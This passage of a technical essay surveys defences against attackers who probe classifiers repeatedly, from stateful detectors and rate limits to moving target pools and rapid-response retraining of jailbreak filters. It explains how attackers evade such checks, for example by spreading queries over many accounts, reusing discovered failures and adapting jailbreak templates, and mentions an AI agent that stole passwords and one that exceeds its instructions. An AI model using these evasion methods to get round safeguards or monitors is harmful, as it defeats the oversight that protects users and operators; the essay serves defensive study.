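In the proof, a low false-positive rate forces $\tau$ to be small compared with the distances between ordinary pictures, and a small $\tau$ makes the detector miss large alterations. But the limit barely changes over the range of false-positive rates that operators care about. Increasing the rate from 0.1% to 1% increases the distance on the right by less than 1%.

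They measured the false positives of Blacklight and another detector on up to a million images, and found that a higher detection rate always came with more false positives. This trade-off was worse when the attacker's alterations were larger. Feng and colleagues found the same with adaptive attacks. A stricter Blacklight setting raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, yet every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

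Test collections also make a detector look better than it is, because they contain few near-duplicates. Consecutive pictures from a security camera can be almost identical without an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed such pictures with ordinary ones and a few attack queries. Blacklight's average false-positive rate in its standard configuration was 31% with CIFAR-10 and 42% with ImageNet, mostly because of the camera pictures. The paper defines this rate in two different ways, so the comparison between detectors is more reliable than the figures themselves. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to remove the false positives, it detected only 67% of the attack queries with CIFAR-10 and 54% with ImageNet.

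Their own detector adds a second check. Once it has found at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether each value of the classifier's confidence in its original answer depends on earlier values. An attacker chooses each query based on previous answers, so the confidence tends to drift, whereas on camera pictures it varies without a pattern. The check is close to a direct test of whether the inputs are independent. It reduced the average false-positive rate to zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, while the detector found nearly all of the attack queries.

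The second check is suited to detecting attackers who search step by step. Someone who resends one misclassified picture gets the same confidence every time, so the check would find no drift and might not flag them. A detector meant to stop the test set attack would need a separate rule for exact repeats.

### Attackers with many accounts

If a detector looks at each account separately, an attacker can divide queries among several accounts. Chen and colleagues accepted this and measured their defence by the number of accounts it forced the attacker to open. Their two standard attacks triggered a detection about once every 51 queries, almost as soon as the detector had the 50 it needed. Each attack therefore requires roughly one account for every 51 queries.

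More efficient attacks need fewer accounts. Feng and colleagues tried two that averaged 67 and 146 queries, which took 2 and 3 accounts respectively. The other attacks they tried took between 14 and 21 accounts. Few services could make new accounts hard enough to get that needing this many would hinder an attacker, unless they required something scarce such as a verified identity.

Blacklight avoids the problem by comparing queries from all users. The fingerprints of a million queries take up only about 2 gigabytes, but a larger store gives each legitimate query more chances to match something by accident. To keep false positives at 0.1% with a million stored queries, the chance that any two unrelated pictures match has to be about one in a billion. A shared store also brings back the problem of legitimate duplicates. If two strangers upload the same popular picture, Blacklight will treat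 the second upload as part of an attack.

### Limits on queries and feedback

Goodfellow recommends limiting the number of queries each user can make, since most honest users need few and a test set attacker needs about $1/r$, where $r$ is the classifier's error rate. A limit therefore helps more when the error rate is low. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that speed, an attacker would find a mistake in under two seconds on average if the error rate were 2%, and in less than an hour if it were $10^{-5}$.

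A limit of 100 queries a day is more useful. It hardly slows the search for a mistake in the 2% classifier, but at an error rate of $10^{-5}$ one account would need almost three years on average. Cunningham and colleagues' testers made 198,000 queries to the final version of Anthropic's classifiers and found one serious weakness. At 100 queries a day, that would take one person with one account more than five years, but a group with 1,000 accounts could do it in two days. A rate limit therefore needs a very accurate classifier and some way of stopping people from opening accounts in bulk. Goodfellow saw rate limits mainly as a way to slow attackers down, so that a classifier which keeps changing can remove weaknesses faster than attackers find them.

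Defenders can also withhold information. An attacker who cannot tell whether a query succeeded does not know which one to repeat. Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account only after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't work out which query gave him away. Withholding information is harder when the attacker can see the result directly. A spammer can check the inbox of his own test account, and someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can usually read its answer.

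Anthropic tried withholding feedback in June 2026 and quickly gave it up. When it released Claude Fable 5, it hid the safeguards that applied to requests about developing frontier language models. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In an explanation reproduced on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. With hidden safeguards, it could release the model sooner and block few harmless requests, but it now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

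Anthropic's reasoning about probing matches what Feng and colleagues found with image detectors, whose rejections gave attackers the information they needed. Its present system gives attackers more information than a bare refusal would, because a blocked request comes back with a category that identifies the classifier responsible, according to Anthropic's billing guide for developers. The category helps honest developers correct mistakes, but it also shows attackers which safeguard they still have to get past. Anthropic was probably right to change its approach, since secrecy is a poor defence when thousands of customers can compare results, and it immediately disadvantages honest users.

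### Charging for failed attempts

If blocked requests are free, an attacker can search for a jailbreak without paying for failed attempts. By September 2026 Anthropic was billing some blocked requests at the model's usual rate. According to Anthropic's platform documentation, the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale". It applies to requests that a classifier refuses before the model has produced any output, in categories covering biology, the development of frontier language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

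In Debenedetti and colleagues' formula for the cost of an attack, the basic cost now applies to blocked queries as well, but being flagged adds no penalty. If a request costs ten cents, a search of 198,000 queries costs $19,800 even if the classifier blocks nearly all of them. This would put off a curious individual, but it is a small obstacle to a group that shares what it finds, since 10,000 people would pay only about $2 each.

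Honest users also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake. Anthropic says it chose categories in which it measures few false positives, which limits where it can use this method. Elsewhere it deliberately accepts more false positives. For example, it gave Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models, so the classifiers also block some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If Anthropic charged for all of those, customers would pay for errors it had chosen to accept.

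Losing access is a heavier penalty. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, allows the company to warn people it suspects of violations, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close their accounts. If one blocked request in a thousand led to a closed account, a search of 198,000 mostly blocked queries would use up nearly 200 accounts. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how easily they can open new accounts.

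### Monitoring whole conversations

The harm in a conversation with a language model may become visible only over many requests, so a monitor has to consider them together. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A filter that examines each request separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. Comparing fingerprints would not help much either, because the requests need not resemble one another.

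In October 2026 Anthropic reported results for a monitoring method based on self-assessment. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. This figure measures agreement between the two, so it doesn't account for misuse that both missed. It also doesn't show how many flags are justified, which depends on how common misuse is. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful and the method catches 78 of them. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right. At that rate, an operator could sensibly use the method to select conversations for a closer check, but suspending users because of a flag alone would mostly punish innocent people.

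In November, Anthropic released a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for organisations that do not allow the company to keep their data. Until then, Anthropic could check these customers' requests only one at a time. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes the aim as finding misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. An automated monitor searches the stored conversations for suspicious patterns and reports any it finds to the customer's security team, without including the prompts or answers. It can also flag an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by breaking into a database.

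Monitoring what conversations are about affects privacy much more than the image detectors do. Blacklight keeps 50 hash values for each picture and never needs the picture again. Chen and colleagues store only 256 numbers for each picture, partly because keeping users' pictures longer than necessary would put their privacy at risk. A monitor that classifies conversations by subject has to read them and keep the earlier parts to connect them with later ones, even though most of the people it monitors will have done nothing wrong.

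Anthropic's new system reduces this intrusion by restricting who can see the data. According to Pogorelec, customers encrypt the stored data with their own keys, and only automated systems can read the conversations, not staff at Anthropic or the cloud companies. Anthropic does not use the material to train its models or classifiers. The company has more freedom with ordinary accounts. It says it uses both automated systems and human review to detect harm once its models are in use.

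These restrictions weaken the defence in some respects. No one at Anthropic can read a flagged conversation to check whether the monitor was right, or use a conversation containing a new jailbreak for rapid response, in which developers retrain a classifier on newly discovered attacks. The reports are also most useful against a dishonest employee or agent of an honest customer, because a customer who was himself the attacker would receive the reports on his own activity. For a hospital or bank that would otherwise have no monitoring across requests, this is still a reasonable trade-off. Pogorelec gives no detection or false-positive rates, so it is hard to say how much protection customers get in return for letting an automated system read everything.

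Monitoring depends on the operator keeping records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anyone who had found a weakness there could have used it repeatedly, and investigators would have had few records of it.

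## Changing the classifier during deployment

Query limits and monitoring make a weakness harder to find and reuse, but they don't remove it from the classifier. A defender can also keep changing the classifier so that inputs it once misclassified stop working. Security engineers call this a moving target defence. They used it on networks and software, for example by loading programs at random memory addresses, before researchers applied it to machine learning.

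### Choosing from a pool or replacing it

Most moving target defences keep a pool of several models and use them in turn or together. The name covers two designs. In one, the operator picks a model at random for each query from a pool that never changes. The odds of each output for a given input stay fixed, so the classifier is still static. In the other, the operator replaces models in the pool with new ones, which changes those odds and makes the classifier dynamic.

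The usual terms don't distinguish between varying a classifier's answers and removing its weaknesses. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) call a defence "dynamic" if it may answer the same input differently from one query to the next, and "hybrid" if it repeats its answers until something triggers a change. A fixed pool of classifiers with random selection is dynamic by their definition, although its weaknesses last as long as the pool does.

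### How Morphence works

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, built an image classifier that replaces its whole pool at intervals. They start from one accurate "base" model and make ten copies of it in three steps:

1. They add small random numbers to each copy's parameters, which shifts its decision boundary.
2. They retrain each copy on its own version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted ones, to recover the lost accuracy. If it does not recover, they start again with smaller random numbers.
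3. They train some of the copies further on adversarial examples: five of the ten for handwritten digits, and eight or nine for CIFAR-10. The others skip this step because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

For each query, all ten members classify the input, and the system returns the most confident member's answer. This choice is not random, so the same input gets the same answer until the pool changes.

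Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) also found a flaw in the rule when they tested it on CIFAR-10. Almost all images altered with the PGD attack went to members without adversarial training, which were confidently wrong, so the system classified only 10% of them correctly. An attacker has to mislead only one member, as long as that member is confident enough. Their new version, *Morphence-2.0*, first measures how unusual an input is compared with the training images, and sends unusual ones only to the adversarially trained members. This raised accuracy against PGD to 28% with a lenient threshold and 52% with a stricter one, but the stricter one lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 83.3% to 79.4%.

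These PGD results favour the defence more than they appear to. The attacker had full access to the base model but not to the pool, so the test measured how well attacks on the base model transferred to its copies.

A pool expires after a set number of queries, $Q_{\max}$, and a new one that the operator has prepared in advance takes over. In the experiments $Q_{\max}$ was 1,000. Let $K$ be the number of pools in reserve, $T_q$ the time per query and $T_n$ the time it takes to build a pool. The reserve lasts until the next pool is ready if

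$$K \, Q_{\max} \, T_q > T_n .$$

A larger reserve allows faster replacement for a while, but a service that runs indefinitely cannot use pools faster than it builds them, so its $Q_{\max}$ has to be at least $T_n/T_q$. If a pool takes an hour to build and the service answers ten queries a second, each pool has to last for 36,000 queries, unless the operator builds several at once.

### How often the classifier has to change

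Suppose that every replacement removes all the old weaknesses and introduces new ones at the same error rate $r$. The attacker then has to start his search again each time. If he makes $Q$ queries between replacements, the exact formula for the test set attack gives his expected number of errors, with $Q$ in place of $m$. Dividing by $Q$ gives the share of his queries that cause errors:

| Error rate $r$ | 1,000 queries between replacements | 100 queries | 10 queries |
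|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% (Morphence-2.0 on CIFAR-10, lenient threshold) | 99.5% | 95% | 58% |
| 2% | 95% | 57% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 5% | 0.5% |

The first row is discouraging because Morphence-2.0 misclassifies about one in six ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who makes all 1,000 queries to a pool therefore fails about five times before finding a mistake, then repeats it for the rest. Even a replacement pool that shared none of the old pool's mistakes would hardly slow him down.

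However, the count includes every user's queries, so an attacker who accounts for 1% of the traffic gets only ten queries to each pool, which puts him in the last column. Replacement therefore protects a busy service with an accurate classifier and strict per-user limits much better than a quiet service with a poor classifier.

### Why one attack works on many members

Replacing the whole pool still leaves some old weaknesses in place. Amich and colleagues used SPSA, a black-box attack that learns from many queries, to alter images until they fooled the first pool. They then submitted the successful images to the next four pools. About 87% of the handwritten digits no longer fooled the classifiers, compared with only 21% of the CIFAR-10 images.

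An attacker can prepare for a new pool by collecting several failures before the current one expires. If each failure has a 79% chance of surviving the change, and they survive independently, three give a 99% chance that at least one still works. For the digits, the attacker would need about 20 for a 94% chance. He can then submit each failure once to the new pool and repeat one that works.

The attacks carry over because the members resemble one another. For each pair of members, Amich and colleagues counted how many of the altered images that fooled the first also fooled the second, and averaged the result over all pairs. The following figures are for pools of four without adversarial training.

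| Training images for the copies | Digits, one-step attack | Digits, SPSA | CIFAR-10, one-step attack | CIFAR-10, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every copy | 88% | 52% | 95% | 84% |
| Transformed differently for each copy | 80% | 40% | 86% | 78% |

Classifiers trained for the same task on similar data tend to share mistakes because they rely on the same features, including unreliable ones, and draw similar boundaries. High accuracy alone does not force this overlap, since two classifiers that each get 2% of inputs wrong could make entirely different errors. Morphence makes shared mistakes more likely because every copy starts as the same base model. It also checks each transformed training image by testing whether the base model classifies it correctly. If it discards the images the base model gets wrong, the copies have little opportunity to unlearn that model's mistakes.

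Larger random changes to the parameters make the copies more different, but past a certain point retraining cannot restore their accuracy. Adversarial training of some copies also helps make them different. Attacks carried over between copies least often when two of the four copies for the digits, or three of the four for CIFAR-10, had adversarial training. When all four had it, the copies became more alike again and attacks carried over more often.

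The protection also depends on the kind of attack. A pool of four without adversarial training correctly classified 91% of the digits under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, while the base model classified none correctly. Against the one-step attack, accuracy rose only from 10% to 18%. The minimal changes found by the Carlini and Wagner attack also rarely carried over between Zhang and colleagues' separately trained copies. An attacker who wants a reusable failure can choose a cruder attack that pushes images further across the decision boundary.

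### Tests on malware detectors

Rashid and Such tested four moving target defences on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. Each detector represented a program as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it uses a certain software library or requests a certain permission. The attackers could change a feature only if doing so did not break the malware, and they did not know they faced a moving target defence.

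In one attack, the attacker queried the detector to label some programs, trained four different substitute models on the answers, and then searched for ways to disguise malware without further guidance from the detector. He submitted altered malware only if it fooled at least three of the four substitutes. In the worst cases, the submitted malware evaded a defence 96% of the time on both Android collections and 42% of the time on the Windows one. These rates exclude malware that failed against the substitutes, so they overstate the share of all malware that an attacker could disguise, but they fairly measure how well he can predict success before risking a live attempt.

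In the other attack, the attacker copied random features from harmless programs into the malware, one at a time, until the detector accepted it. Averaged over all the defences tested, including some that do not change during deployment, the attack succeeded with 72% and 90% of the malware in the two Android datasets and 69% of the Windows malware. It usually took fewer than 150 queries. Reusing exactly the same changes on many malicious programs worked much less well, with average success rates of 20% or lower, though one defence let through 77% in the worst case.

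The researchers also resubmitted each successful program 100 times. Against three of the four defences, it got through every time:

- MTDeep (an earlier design) calculates the best odds for choosing among its models. On malware, the best odds were always 100% for one model, so it never used the others.
- DeepMTD builds new models only when the system is idle, and its answers hardly varied in the tests.
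- Morphence changes after a set number of queries, about 1,000 here. A hundred repeats fit easily within that budget, so this result says little about which failures survive a renewal.

The fourth defence, StratDef, chooses at random among models of different types, such as decision trees and neural networks. Resubmitted malware from the substitute-model attack evaded it 95% of the time on one Android collection, 65% on the other and 53% on the Windows programs. The last figure is close to 50%, the lowest rate that a random choice with fixed odds can achieve against repetition. StratDef was also among the hardest defences to evade initially. Rashid and Such credit the variety of its models and recommend mixing model types instead of making ten variations on one neural network.

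Researchers inferred Morphence's schedule from the outside by submitting a single input 10,000 times. The answer was different from roughly query 3,000 to 5,000 and again from 7,000 to 8,000, which suggested that the pool changed about every 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish a search within the life of one pool. The results also suggest that around seven of the ten pools agreed on that input, so most renewals didn't change the answer.

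Rashid and Such therefore advise operators to change the classifier at times that do not depend only on what users do. This hides the schedule better than counting queries does, but an attacker who sends many queries no longer brings the next renewal closer. An operator could instead replace the pool after a random time or a maximum number of queries, whichever comes first.

Two defences, Morphence and an ensemble rule that blocks a program if any member flags it as malicious, resisted some attacks well but produced more false positives than most of the other defences. This is a serious drawback for a malware detector because false alarms take up analysts' time.

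### Adjusting the classifier to each query

In test-time adaptation, a much faster kind of change, the system adjusts the model or the input after a query arrives and before answering it. In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) argue that this lets the defender move last, because the attacker has to choose how to alter the input before the model adapts to it.

Their method, called dent, adjusts the model to make its answer more confident. If $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$, dent reduces the entropy

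$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and largest when it spreads it evenly. Dent does this in small steps, changing only a few of the parameters, and can also blur the image. A per-input attacker tries to push an image across a decision boundary, while dent tries to move the prediction away from boundaries.

On CIFAR-10, dent raised one robust model's accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 74.7%, or to 82.3% when it adjusted the parameters separately for each image. Ten adjustment steps took about 26 times as much computation as running the model unadjusted. The 74.7% result used 30 steps, which would take about 75 times as much if computation keeps rising at the same rate per step.

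Dent adjusts its parameters to each batch of images and resets them afterward. The adjustment depends only on the model and the batch, so anyone who resubmits a whole batch gets the same answers. Wang and colleagues write that the attacker "never hits the same defense twice", but that is not true of an attacker who resubmits a batch. If the operator mixes images from several users in one batch, the answer for an image may vary with the other images, but the system still retains nothing from a failure. Under the definition used for static classifiers, a procedure that starts afresh on every query is still one fixed rule, though it takes longer to compute.

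Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine such methods, not including dent, against per-input attacks on CIFAR-10. All nine were less robust than their designers had reported. The table gives the share of attacked images that each defence classified correctly.

| What the defence does before answering | Reported | Measured | Same model without the defence | Running time, compared with the model alone |
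|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the image through a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Alters the image to lower the model's confidence in wrong answers | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alters the image to look less like an attack to a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Alters the image using comparisons with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
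| Alters the image to strengthen the model's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Cleans the image in one step using a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| Corrects the network's internal activity (smaller alterations allowed) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0% | 59 times |
| Alters the image until two versions of it get similar answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 518 times |
| Removes noise with an image-generating model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% | 176 times |

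The first four defenses made a robust model slightly worse, and the fifth left it unchanged. The last four added some robustness to models that had almost none, but those models remained far less robust than adversarially trained ones, which need no extra computation at query time.

Several of the original tests used weak attacks. Some designers ran AutoAttack on the plain model and then tested the defended model on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns an image unaltered when its attack fails, and the plain models were already robust, so most of the "attacked" images in these tests were unaltered.

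The fifth defence raises the model's confidence in each prediction without changing the prediction. This disrupts attacks that follow the confidence scores but leaves every mistake in place. An attack that used only the predicted labels worked equally well with and without the defence.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) soon cast doubt on Dent too. It lists work by Wang and colleagues among defences that learn from the inputs they receive, and reports a new attack that breaks earlier defences of this kind. However, it also reports that retraining the model adversarially at test time, with fresh randomness, made it significantly more robust against the attacks tried. In this case, the attacker cannot calculate in advance which model he will face.

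### Replacing a leaked model

Goodfellow hoped that an attacker's private copy of a dynamic classifier would stop being useful. He describes an attacker who knows everything about the model at one moment but cannot predict its updates, so this knowledge soon goes out of date. He calls this "white fading to black box".

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, studied a similar case, in which an attacker breaks into a server and steals the model, and the owner notices, retires the stolen version and deploys another. When the replacement was trained from scratch on similar data, attacks built on stolen versions still worked on it 86.6% of the time on average, even though each attack aimed to produce one particular wrong answer.

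Their system, Neo, therefore adds a filter. To make each version different, the owner adds a different set of unrelated, computer-generated images to the training data for each class. This lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.7 percentage points, but it shifts the model's confidence on other inputs. An attack tailored to the stolen version will fit the new version slightly less well, even if it fools both.

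The filter measures this gap. Let $F_{\text{new}}$ be the current version, $F_1, \dots, F_i$ the stolen ones, and $y$ the current version's answer to an input $x$. The loss $\ell$ is low when a version is confident in $y$. The filter calculates

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{j \le i}\big[\ell(F_{\text{new}}(x), y) - \ell(F_j(x), y)\big]$$

and rejects the input if $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which the owner sets by measuring ordinary images. On these, all the versions are about equally confident and the difference is close to zero.

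After one theft, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on every task, at a false-positive rate of 5%. An attacker who steals several versions can build attacks that fool all of them, and these are harder to catch because they fit each version less closely. After seven thefts, the filter caught 81% of such attacks on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues counted a model as recovered while no more than 20% of attacks succeeded. By that measure, Neo could recover from an average of 7 to 11 thefts, compared with fewer than two for the other methods they tried. Attackers who knew how Neo works usually reduced this number by less than one, although one approach lowered it from 7.1 to 5.4 on CIFAR-10.

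Rejecting one in twenty ordinary queries would be too much for most services. If the filter rejected no ordinary queries, the system could still recover from about four thefts. Each theft also adds running time, because the filter has to run every stolen version on every query. After seven thefts, a CIFAR-10 query took 35 milliseconds instead of 5.

The 20% limit is reasonable if the attacker has to start again with each image. Shan and colleagues justify it partly by noting that such an attacker would need five or more attempts on average to cause one error. But five attempts is very few if the attacker can reuse what he finds, because he doesn't have to repeat the search for each image.

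Neo also offers little protection against attackers who exploit the classifier's ordinary mistakes. If the stolen and current versions all misclassify an unaltered photograph with similar confidence, $\Delta(x)$ is close to zero and the filter lets it through. An attacker with three stolen versions could look for photographs that all three misclassify, and could reasonably expect the fourth to misclassify many of them too. The experiments did not include this attack, but it would be a natural one to try, since the ImageNet versions misclassified about 22% of ordinary pictures.

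### How far and how fast a classifier can change

One of Goodfellow's two reservations about his proposal was that a moving decision boundary has to stay near the correct one, or the classifier will get ordinary inputs wrong. Two classifiers that each misclassify 2% of ordinary inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, so a defender has little room to change the classifier. Goodfellow suggested that the classifier could abstain on inputs near the boundary, where its answers would otherwise become too predictable.

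His second reservation is that an update can ruin a model, which is why developers freeze models. Morphence deals with this by checking every copy's accuracy before using it, which limits how often the pool can change. Dent returns to its original parameters after each batch, which prevents both errors and improvements from building up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a dynamic defence that kept its changes could drift. None of these systems changes continually in the way Goodfellow had in mind.

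He also expected that a changing classifier might show no measurable benefit until the defender combined it with other protections. The poor results for pools and test-time adaptation are therefore not enough to refute him, although a proposal is hard to test if testing each part on its own can't refute it. A fairer test would combine the parts. Rashid and Such suggest adding stateful detection to a moving target defence, so that the operator can change the classifier when an attack seems to be under way instead of waiting for the next scheduled renewal.

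## Retraining after each discovered attack

Replacing a classifier on a schedule does not target its weaknesses, so many of them remain. A defender who has caught an attack can do better by training the classifier on that attack. Language model researchers call this rapid response, and developers use it to repair the filters that screen prompts and answers.

### From one caught attack to a new filter

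The cycle starts when the operator notices a successful attack through monitoring, a bug report or a complaint. A language model then writes many variants of the attack, and the developers retrain the filter on these variants and on harmless requests, so that it does not learn to block everything. They deploy the new version, and attackers start looking for another weakness.

A jailbreak is often a template that can be filled with any forbidden request. A filter trained on a single example might learn to recognise only that example. The variants keep the style of the attack but change the request, which teaches the filter to recognise the template.

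A separate filter is also much easier to update than the language model it protects. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so the model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A chatbot's operator runs the filter on its own servers and can protect every user by replacing it once, whereas an antivirus vendor has to get the update onto each customer's machine.

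### The first benchmark

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this approach. It used six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones, each behind a filter that screened prompts. Some strategies disguise a request, for example by putting it in a cipher. Others use a second language model to rewrite a prompt until it works, or to steer a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject.

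The defender saw a few successful attacks from each strategy and updated the system. Peng and colleagues then tested it with new requests, using both the same strategies and altered versions of them, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. They compared five ways of responding:

| Method | How it uses the observed attacks and their variants |
|---|---|
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks but few harmless prompts |
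| Fine-tuning | The developers train the existing filter further on attacks and harmless prompts |
| Embedding | A small classifier learns to tell attacks from harmless prompts, using a numerical summary of each text |
| Examples in the prompt | The filter receives the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt |
| Defensive suffix | A language model writes a passage that the system adds to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack |

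Fine-tuning worked best. After one observed example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for the altered ones, averaged over the three models. Text patterns reduced the success rate of the same strategies more than fifteenfold but were much less effective against altered attacks. Fine-tuning hardly increased the share of harmless prompts that the system refused. Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the original filter had not been trained on prompts from the collection they used, so fine-tuning on that collection made it better at recognising them.

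Most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from training on variants of the observed attacks. When the developers trained the filter only on repeated copies of those attacks, 12% of attacks using the same or altered strategies still succeeded. With up to 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%.

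The 93.6% reduction leaves about a sixteenth of the original success rate. An altered attack that worked half the time before the update would still work about 3% of the time, so an attacker who could try freely would need about 31 attempts on average to succeed. The researchers also chose the alterations themselves, and an attacker who studied the updated filter might find a better one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew how the response worked could design attacks around it.

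The benchmark assumes that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, even if he could not recognise it in time to block it. This is plausible when a careful check is too slow or expensive to run during every conversation. In the experiments, another language model judged which attacks had succeeded, and the defender always received an example of each strategy. In practice, he may never see a jailbreak if the attacker uses it rarely, or only in conversations that the operator has promised not to read.

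Developers have since adopted the method. Huang, Chang and colleagues report in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that Anthropic uses it in the AI Safety Level 3 safeguards it introduced in 2025, and that OpenAI has proposed similar systems that use AI agents.

### How a frozen filter decays

A filter that isn't retrained misses more attacks over time. Piet and colleagues measured this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on them. Those 3,000 use only 76 templates, each repeated about 40 times on average with different forbidden requests.

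The researchers had no record of how often people used each template, so they estimated it from the votes. They assumed that novices chose templates with many votes, while experienced users chose those gaining votes fastest. The changes over time therefore partly reflect these assumptions, although the templates and votes are real.

A detector trained on the first month of data and then frozen missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Most of the later attacks still resembled the earlier ones, and the detector's confidence fell slowly. Piet and colleagues relied on this gradual change to update the detector without human help. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, then trained the next version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct.

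This self-training reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% over the whole period, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Paying people to label every new prompt did no better. Self-training worked much less well, however, when the detector started with only one week of human labels:

| Human-labelled data at the start | Later training | False-positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
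| One month | None | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| One month | Weekly, with its own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One month | Weekly, with human labels | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| One week | None | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly, with its own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| One week | Monthly, with its own labels | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| One week | Weekly, with human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Monthly self-training was still enough with a month of initial labels, but gave almost no benefit with only a week of them. The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain. This worked slightly worse than not retraining at all, probably because the detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about.

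These figures probably understate how quickly a filter decays in 2026. The data are from 2023, and the study covers only human-written, single-message jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. Attackers who can test prompts against the filter have no reason to change their methods gradually, and automated tools now let them try many combinations quickly.

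### Finding attacks that the filter misses

Self-training can make a mistake permanent. If the detector misses a completely new kind of jailbreak, it labels the prompt as harmless, and the next version learns from that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does to a language model instead of its wording.

Active monitoring begins with prompts that have already produced a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. To test how reusable the jailbreak is, the system combines it with ten other forbidden requests, each for a different kind of harm, and submits the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the jailbreak as universal.

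The researchers tested both methods on unfamiliar attacks using two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% from one program and 79% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. On the familiar jailbreaks, active monitoring did worse than the detector, missing 4.1% of those that produced harmful answers, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

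That false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking on a busy service, and Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to point human analysts to new threats. The analysts could then add confirmed attacks to the training data. The two methods work well together because they miss different attacks. Active monitoring found three quarters of the jailbreaks that the detector missed and that got a harmful answer.

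### How long a weakness stays usable

Retraining helps only if it happens soon enough. Let $D$ be the average time from one repair until attackers find the next weakness, and $P$ the average time from that discovery until the repaired filter enters service. Each cycle lasts $D + P$, and attackers can use the weakness for $P$ of it, so in the long run

$$\text{share of time with a usable weakness} = \frac{P}{D+P}.$$

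If attackers need 30 days to find each weakness and the defender needs 3 days to repair it, attackers can exploit the classifier for $3/33$, or about 9%, of the time. A static classifier is never repaired, so this share approaches 100%, as in Goodfellow's argument about repetition.

| Discovery time $D$ | Repair time $P$ | Share of time with a usable weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 hours | 1.6% |
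| 30 days | 3 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 180 days | 86% |
| 300 days | 3 days | 1% |

Only the ratio of repair time to discovery time matters, so halving the repair time from 3 days to 1.5 does as much good as doubling the discovery time from 30 days to 60. Shortening the repair time should be easier for most defenders, since they control much of the repair process but cannot control who is searching for attacks.

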